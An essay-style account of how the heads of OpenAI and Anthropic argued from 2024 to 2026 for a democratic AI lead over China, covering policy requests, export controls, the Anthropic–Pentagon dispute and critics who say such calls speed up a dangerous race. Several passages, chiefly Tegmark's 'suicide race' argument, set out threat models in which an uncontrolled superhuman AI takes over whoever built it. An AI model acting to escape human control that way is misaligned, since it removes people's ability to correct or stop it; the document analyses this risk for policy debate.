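# AI lab leaders' calls for a democratic lead over China, and the critique that they speed up a race

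## Background and Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed

Since 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, have publicly argued for a democratic lead, meaning that the United States and its allies should have more capable AI than China and other authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in a newspaper op-ed in July 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the entente strategy, a plan for a coalition of democracies, later that year. Critics argue that such calls make rivals speed up and cut safety work, which raises the danger for everyone (the racing critique).

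The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Most of those companies, including Google, are American. DeepSeek is one of the best-known Chinese ones. In May 2025, Senator Eric Schmitt said China was perhaps two to six months behind in language models and a couple of years behind in chips, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025).

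Chips matter because developers improve models largely by using more computation. Michael Intrator told the same hearing that the computation behind advanced models had grown about 100,000-fold since 2018 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). His company, CoreWeave, rents out computing power and so has a financial interest in the claim. American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies can still build models under these rules, but they have less computation for training them and running them at scale.

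Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If that work fails in a very capable system, the result could be loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop the system. The danger does not depend on the developer's nationality, which is one reason to want the United States and China to cooperate.

Altman gave that reason himself in June 2023, when he told a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference by video that China should play a key role in shaping safety guardrails. He said that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that alignment was hard enough to need "the best minds from around the world" (Zheng, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*).

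### The argument of the op-ed

Thirteen months later, the emphasis had shifted. Altman said in an interview with Axios, "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). The next day, 25 July 2024, The Washington Post published his op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?"

Altman's op-ed opens with a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations build AI in a way that spreads its benefits and widens access to it. In the other, nations or movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their own power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote, in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). He argued that America was ahead but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. If they succeeded, he wrote, they would force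 companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and keep tight control of AI's scientific and medical benefits.

As evidence of the rivals' intentions, Altman cites Vladimir Putin's statement that whoever wins the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither shows that Russia or China could take the lead. Putin's remark is weak evidence even of ambition, since it describes what the winner would gain and not a plan to win. China's target carries more weight because it is stated government policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US-China race largely a fiction, on the grounds that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and the real competition is mainly between American companies. "Fiction" seems too strong when the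 gap between the two countries is only months. Still, a small gap can result from ordinary commercial catching-up as well as from a state's bid for dominance, and Altman's evidence does not show which explains it.

He then made four proposals:

1. **Security.** Companies and government should together develop defences that stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
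2. **Infrastructure.** The country needs far more data centres and power plants. Altman's precedent was the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he credited with keeping the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
3. **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and say which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
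4. **Global norms.** The world needs new ways to agree on how to develop and deploy AI, with a role for the global south, as noted by McKay, in *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development*.

Under the fourth heading, Altman also wrote that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue, which summaries of the piece tend to omit. He offered two existing bodies as possible models, without choosing between them. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and counts China as a member. The other was ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise internet addresses. An agency like the IAEA would bring China under common rules from early on, while something like ICANN would begin as an American creation that other countries join later.

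### Are there only two options?

Altman's two futures combine the question of which country leads in AI with the question of what the leader does with it. Considering these questions separately reveals other possible outcomes. The United States could lead while a few companies, or a government, use AI to concentrate power. A developer in any country could also lose control of its system, in which case neither of Altman's futures would come about.

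Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is more defensible if it is only about leadership. Somebody will be ahead, whoever is ahead will have the most say over the rules, and a country that declines to compete gives up that position. That is a reasonable point, but it leaves room to compete and negotiate at once, as the United States and China did in 2024. Their diplomats and experts met in Geneva for a long session on AI risk, and the two governments later issued a joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* treats the statement as proof that the two countries can manage risks together while competing hard. It is modest proof, since a simple statement about one use of AI took more than a year to negotiate. But Altman's own call for dialogue suggests that he also thought competition and cooperation were compatible, so "no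 third option" overstates even his position.

Altman also mostly assumes, rather than argues, that an American company's lead is a democratic lead. He wrote that democratic AI is ahead because the American political system "has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics" to innovate. That may explain the lead, but it does not show that voters or their representatives will have any say in how the companies use it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds a similar assumption among executives and senators. It labels this assumption "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building the technology.

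OpenAI's later definition of democratic AI does little to fill the gap. Announcing a programme for foreign governments in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave three examples of democratic principles: people's freedom to choose how they direct AI, a bar on governments using AI to amass control, and a free market. All three restrain the state or leave the choice to customers, and none gives a legislature or an electorate a hand in what the company builds. (OpenAI did add that it was interested in "global democratic input to shape AI", without saying what form this would take.)

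A good reply is that an American company works under independent courts, a free press and elected legislatures that can regulate it, while a Chinese company does not. That difference is real, but how much it matters depends on whether those institutions can actually regulate, and OpenAI's requests to government in 2025 bear directly on that.

### The objection from OpenAI's business

Critics noticed at once that the op-ed's proposals would also help OpenAI. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Eurasia Group analyst Scott Bade said that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" and that every emerging technology industry makes this pitch for subsidies. In the same article, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it.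 The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* later observed that "commercial diplomacy", which combines export controls with exporting American AI to friendly states, also describes OpenAI's market.

The best answer is that a company can profit from a true claim. Others with different stakes share the worry. Anthropic agrees about the threat but wants tighter chip controls. When the Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, Just Security found concern about China in nearly every submission it reviewed. This supports Altman somewhat, but it is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to favour scarcity, and everyone who wrote to the administration knew that its declared policy was American "global dominance" in AI.

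Although the objection does not refute the op-ed, it is a reason to consider each request separately and ask whether someone who feared a Chinese lead, but had no stake in OpenAI, would also make it. Such a person would clearly want to protect model weights, since theft would hand a rival the result of an expensive training run. They would also have reason to want more data centres and power plants, because a lead needs computation, but that does not mean the public should carry the financial risk. The 2025 requests are more mixed by this test.

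### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, the administration's forthcoming AI strategy. In the cover letter, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". His main evidence was R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had recently released. He rated it at best on par with several American models, and took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI then cited China in support of each of its five requests.

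| Request | What OpenAI wanted | How China supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Relief from state AI laws for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government, including liability protections | States can enforce their laws more easily on American firms than on Chinese ones, so China gains |
| Export controls | Strict controls on China, with more countries in the group that has the freest access to American AI | Countries that do not build on American technology may build on China's |
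| Copyright | Continued freedom to train on copyrighted works under the fair use doctrine | Chinese developers will use the data anyway |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise flow to projects that the Communist Party backs |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval and procurement, and custom models for national security | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

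Fortune (2025) remarked on how often the document invoked China, and summed up its suggestion as being that China will take the lead if OpenAI does not get its way.

The argument about competition with China works least well for copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Even if China will ignore copyright, this compares only American companies that train freely with American companies that cannot train on the material at all. It leaves out the option of training on the material and paying for it. Paying would add to OpenAI's expenses and might slow it down, but the submission does not show that the United States would lose its lead as a result.

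Preemption raises the earlier question about democracy. Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that year. His example of what to override was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models that had failed the year before. It is fair to object to fifty different sets of rules, and Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state law, which would itself be a democratic decision. But in place of the state rules, OpenAI offered a federal partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The submission does not estimate how much delay the state laws would cause, so readers cannot compare it with China's lag of some months.

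Lehane came close to conceding the critics' point in his wording on exports. He described export markets with two terms from sales planning. The "Total Addressable Market" was every country except China and its few allies, and the "Serviceable Addressable Market" was those that prefer to build on "democratic rails". The proposal kept the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries by their access to American chips. Countries did not have to hold elections to qualify for the top or middle tier. A country could enter the top tier by committing to deploy AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms, if it also posed little risk of passing chips on to China. The middle tier was only for countries with a record of such leaks.

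On 7 May 2025, OpenAI turned this into a product called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres at home, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and co-finance a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that OpenAI had launched in January with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI aimed for ten projects with partner countries in the first phase. In the announcement, it referred to "authoritarian versions of AI" without naming China. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025). In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) named China, contrasting Stargate with the country's "autocratic version of AI" and pointing to the ten nuclear reactors that Beijing had approved the year before.

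Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee the day after the launch, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he repeated the op-ed's line that infrastructure is destiny and asked for "a lot more of it". He also wrote that American-led AI must prevail over an authoritarian version. He did not mention China by name in the statement, but the senators did at the hearing. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how far ahead America was, Altman answered "not a huge amount of time". When asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect the race, he called it "disastrous" and said that rules limiting data, infrastructure or products would send customers to somebody else's better product.

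Lima-Strong saw this as a marked change from two years earlier, when Altman had openly embraced regulation before another Senate committee. The change was one of degree. Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, though he had become more afraid of policy going too far, and he endorsed a risk-based approach and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Schatz also pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style prior approval, the option Altman had criticized most strongly. Altman was fairly candid about his motive. While explaining why American companies had to win at the product level, he said he was "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

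The op-ed's fourth proposal, global norms, had little place in any of these requests, but it returned in 2026. In May, hours before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a US-led governance body with China as a member, perhaps modeled on the IAEA. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) also reported that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers thought this better than leaving every country to improvise, but wanted an international agency so that a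 handful of companies or powerful states would not make the decisions. By August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman had also talked with the White House about tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately slowing gains in capability. In September he publicly supported pacing.

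## Dario Amodei's entente strategy, 2024 to mid-2026

Dario Amodei left his post as vice president of research at OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In October 2024, three months after Altman's op-ed, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long and mostly hopeful essay on how "powerful AI" could transform medicine, poverty and work. He defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He also called it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The entente strategy takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay, and he called it his "current guess". The name came from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation.

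### From chips to a coalition

The strategy has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for powerful AI.
2. It scales up quickly, which means training models with ever more computation.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. It uses its advantage in AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
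6. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain as everyone else.

The early steps of Amodei's entente strategy were already under way in 2024. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies the new element as the idea of using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing.

Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace, and he noted that propaganda and surveillance help autocrats most. He therefore thought democracies would have to win the advantage deliberately. He allowed that this advantage might be "just a temporary one", but thought democracies might make it durable. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

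The last step is the hardest to believe. Amodei also hoped that AI services that dictators could not block would help dissidents undermine them. A ruling party that took the bargain would give up military competition and let in a technology that the other side expects to weaken its rule. It might well prefer to spend more on its own AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose reply to Amodei is part of the racing critique, reported that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and Beijing could easily read it the same way. For China, then, the plan depends mainly on pressure. The bargain is more attractive to countries that are neither close allies nor rivals, since they gain the benefits and have less to lose.

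### The case for export controls

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 seemed to undermine the third step. If a Chinese company could come close to the best American models at much lower cost, withholding chips seemed less likely to hold China back. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so its low cost was roughly what the trend predicted. He argued that companies spend such savings on training smarter models, because those are worth so much more. So at any given time, whoever has more chips can build the better AI, and greater efficiency makes each chip more valuable.

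His figure also implies a limit on what the controls can do. Suppose China has a tenth of American developers' computation, and its developers find or copy the same efficiency gains. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall tenfold in about 20 months, so China would reach each level of capability about 20 months after the United States. With a hundredth of the computation, the delay would be about 40 months. The calculation is crude because it holds China's supply of chips fixed, but it suggests that export controls can delay China's access to powerful AI by roughly one to three years and cannot prevent it permanently.

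Amodei thought that delaying China's access to chips could be enough. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips by then, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could prevent the bipolar outcome.

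DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought some were probably smuggled, while others were legal when shipped or still legal. He argued that trade worth $1 billion can be hidden, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder. This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had proved export controls useless, since the controls only have to stop China from getting millions of chips.

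The essay also changed Amodei's account of how a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. In 2024 his plan was for the coalition to grow by attracting members. He expected AI to help build better AI, but thought this would have less effect than people might imagine, because other bottlenecks would limit what extra intelligence could do. By January 2025 he saw this feedback loop as the main route to a lasting lead, and a year later he was warning that whoever entered it first might pull far ahead of everyone else. The new account makes even a short lead much more valuable, and it gives China a stronger reason to hurry if its leaders believe it.

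404 Media objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. Amodei replied partly in a footnote, writing that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine and that the aim was only to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. But the same chips serve both civilian and military purposes, so under the controls China would have to get many of the benefits from AI that runs in other countries, on those countries' terms.

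In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls were the most important national security policy in any field (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He estimated that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and expected America to stay strongly ahead in hardware for ten years. He conceded that the controls might stimulate China's own chip industry.

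### How a lead could buy time for safety

Amodei gave his fullest account of how leading in AI relates to safety in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He admitted that taking time to build AI carefully was "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He thought it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

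Amodei proposed slowing autocracies by denying them chips for a few years, which he argued would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. This approach is attractive because it does not require China's consent. Amodei had told the Council that he supported talks with China about AI but was not especially optimistic about them. He thought the two countries might agree on limited measures against AI systems acting on their own, and on more if strong evidence of that danger appeared.

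The safety benefit of the buffer depends first on its size. With a two-year lead, American developers could spend an extra year on testing and still be a year ahead. With a lead of two to six months, Senator Schmitt's figure, the same year would put them behind. Schmitt's larger figure for chips suggests that a big lead in hardware had produced only a small one in models. Amodei expected export controls to widen the gap in computation with the next generation of data centres, but he became more cautious about how long the controls could work. In 2025 he spoke of ten years of strong hardware leadership. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, he wrote that denying China chips can work for a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own.

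The strategy also depends on developers using the buffer for safety, and a lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it was unsure that it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. He proposed a common legal framework for companies in democracies as a remedy, but in the 2026 essay he acknowledged that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on chips and regulation. Without such a framework, there is little reason to expect companies to use the extra time to be more careful.

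The strategy's goals also conflict. The coalition has to scale quickly and enter the feedback loop first to make a temporary lead durable, but it has to give up some of that lead to make development safer. If the lead is large, it can do some of each, but it cannot use the same months for both. Amodei seemed to recognise this when he described the result as only "a slight moderation" in the pace of development.

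RAND has since published a strategy that avoids the problem by not depending on a lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI), whatever course the technology takes. They say their strategy is not a plan to win the race or restrict its pace.

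### Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, fully accepts the case against selling chips to China but disagrees with much of what Amodei builds on it. He thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes, and he remarks that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

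Amodei's defenders, like Altman's, can reply that American voters and courts can restrain whoever holds the power. Mowshowitz answers that advanced AI may erode the foundations of democracy everywhere, because governments will no longer need large numbers of people to run the economy or the military. Amodei concedes much of this in his essay, where he worries that democracy's social contract may fail once citizens lose their economic leverage. A democracy's lead is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the country is likely to remain a democracy. The defenders' reply is also weak for people outside the coalition, who cannot vote in American elections.

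Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei rules out slowing down and does not even discuss building the capacity to do so later. Amodei's objection that nobody could enforce a slowdown on China is serious, but it fits poorly with his case for export controls. If powerful AI takes millions of chips, and trade in chips on that scale is hard to hide, then governments could at least monitor chips under an agreement. Counting chips would not reveal what a data centre is training, and it would become less useful as China made more of its own. Still, it is enough to make preparation worthwhile, even for someone who doubts that China would agree today. The two "We Must Pace the Frontier" essays returned to the question in September 2026.

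### Limits at home and the dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei feared that democracies, too, could abuse powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay, he ranked the actors he feared might use it to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies fourth. He reasoned that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom refuse, whereas a handful of people could operate a drone army or a surveillance system. He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way that does not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considered mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda clearly unacceptable, but found fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because they could also help to defend a country like Ukraine.

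Some critics found this unconvincing from a military supplier. According to The Decoder, they pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Current Affairs accused Amodei of presenting a simplistic picture in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, while he helped arm a government that had just invaded another country.

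A month after the essay appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models or lose its contract. The department wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted to keep those exceptions. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the act implied that its model was essential.

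Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. On surveillance, he objected in principle. He argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a full picture of a person's life. On autonomous weapons, his main objection was that current models were too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

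Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. The Pentagon had a reasonable point that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to act within the law. Anthropic answered that it claimed no role in operational decisions and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use. A company may also refuse a sale, and the Pentagon had other contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

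President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. Amodei responded by telling CBS News that he believed in defending the country from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", according to Fortune (2026). In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

Courts have since split over the designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that overly constrained models might shut down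 during an operation. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and in November Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute is awkward for the entente strategy, which Amodei had said would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. A democratic government punished a leading developer for insisting on limits that were meant to distinguish democracies from their rivals. Reuters also reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, a loss that would not help an American lead. However, Anthropic was able to sue the government and won at least one of its cases, which supports the argument that American institutions offer some protection. That protection was partial and slow, and one company's refusal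 achieves little if its competitors will supply the same service.

### The coalition in 2026

By June 2026 Amodei was asking for laws to set limits that a contract could not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons within the United States and requiring such weapons elsewhere to respond to court orders and legislation. He also wanted to stop the government from buying bulk data for domestic surveillance.

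In the same essay, Amodei expands the entente into a plan for a "global coalition" whose members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other against hostile AI, coordinate their safety rules and spread the economic benefits. His reason for urgency is unchanged. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

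Amodei changed the conditions for joining the coalition between 2024 and 2026. In his 2024 proposal, countries would receive AI's benefits in return for supporting a strategy to promote democracy, and rivals had to give up competing. In the 2026 version, the coalition would start with democracies but admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. This is a more plausible offer to a country like Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. It probably makes little difference to China's leaders, whose surveillance state would still disqualify them.

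Amodei also asked for binding regulation of American companies. Outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Such a law would supply part of the legal framework that his buffer argument needs. One of the four dangers is automated AI research, the feedback loop that he had earlier expected to make a temporary lead permanent and now wanted regulators to check before anyone relied on it.

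Amodei and Altman agree that democracies must lead, but they differ over how to get the lead. OpenAI wanted to win over other countries by exporting American AI, while Amodei rejects the idea that spreading the American "technology stack" amounts to winning and puts far more weight on keeping chips from China. He is also more open about seeking military superiority and more specific about what democratic governments should not do with it. Altman was more willing in 2024 to propose an international body that might include China. He had also asked the Senate for rules that would not slow companies down, whereas by June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release.

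## The critics' argument that calls for a lead speed up a race

The critics' argument is older than Altman's and Amodei's statements. In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, took up the warning and described one such risk, that people who see research as a fierce competition start to treat ethical considerations as impediments. Amodei's 2024 essay proposed a specific strategy that critics could attack.

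### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) appeared within days of that essay. Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, objects above all to the entente strategy's call for "scaling quickly", which he reads as jargon for racing to build AGI. He argues as follows:

1. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
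2. AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
3. An AI that is smarter than humans and that nobody controls will by default take over, whoever built it.
4. The race therefore has no human winner. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both lose massively if either one finishes.

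The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that nobody will know how to control AGI in time. Tegmark notes that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to years, and that most alignment work had trained language models not to say harmful things rather than not to want them. He expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other programs, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. This is good evidence that nobody knew how to control AGI in 2024, but weaker evidence that nobody will learn how in time. Tegmark bases that prediction largely on his own knowledge of the field.

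Tegmark proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set binding safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that their products meet them. AGI would have to wait until a developer could give a numerical guarantee of safety. His benchmark is the nuclear reactor, whose meltdown risk must be shown to be below 0.0001% a year. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, then align them and press other countries to follow.

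### Replies to Tegmark

Readers of the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader, Noosphere89, thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25% and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, without action to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. Someone with those estimates might reasonably accept a race. Another reader pointed out that a human dictatorship can last only if humans keep control of AI. If the chance of keeping control is 20%, a 75% chance of dictatorship in that case is only 15% overall. People who agree about the threat from dictators can therefore still disagree about racing if they differ on how likely humans are to keep control.

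A reader, Akash, asked what the United States should do if clear evidence emerged that China was rushing to build AGI. Tegmark answered that restraint does not depend on an agreement, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that would disempower it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

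The best reply to Tegmark is that leaders may accept some risk of losing control if they think the alternative is domination by the other side. They could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for the military. Self-interest alone would restrain both governments only if both already believe that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable. Otherwise, each has to trust that the other is applying its rules everywhere, which requires the kind of international agreement that Tegmark hoped to do without.

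A pause would also become harder to enforce over time. One reader expected that within ten years the cost of training a self-improving AGI could fall far enough for small private data centres, and eventually personal computers, to train one. Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold each year. If that continued for a decade, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000. The trend may not last that long, but a pause that relies on watching large data centres would probably work for only a limited time.

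Other readers objected that Tegmark's definition of tool AI assumes people can control it. Human control of a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is easy to show, but the dispute is about whether people can control a general assistant. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted "superassistants" and allow more limited ones. Regulators would still have to decide where the limit lies.

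### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. Their argument doesn't require showing that alignment is hard.

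A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up, or can see what is coming and interfere. But a sudden leap leaves developers the least time to work out how to control the system. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat any army would also have the same power at home, over Congress, the courts and voters, and would have built it quickly and in secret. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

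Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore a weak objection to much of what OpenAI requested in 2025, such as data centres and faster permits. It applies more directly to Amodei, who wants military superiority and came to expect a lasting lead from AI that helps build better AI.

They also argue that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do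 the same is more than one in nine. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two, and if it got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman propose verification as a way to build trust. They expect it to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because companies train frontier models to sell, and the same data centres can serve both civilian and military projects.

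Another of their examples shows how a state could rationally race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, racing is the better choice, because it carries a 10% chance of disaster instead of 20%.

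The result can change if Chinese dominance is less bad than losing control. If its harm is *e*, on a scale where losing control is 1, and a Chinese project also has a 10% risk of losing control, then holding back has an expected harm of 0.02 + 0.18*e*, compared with 0.10 for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *e* is below about 0.44. Even if *e* is 1, holding back is better if an agreement can reduce the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

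### How hostility and the size of the lead affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes this attitude to the rival in a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the care it took determines the chance that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e* and a catastrophe at 0, where *e* is enmity. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with enmity, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

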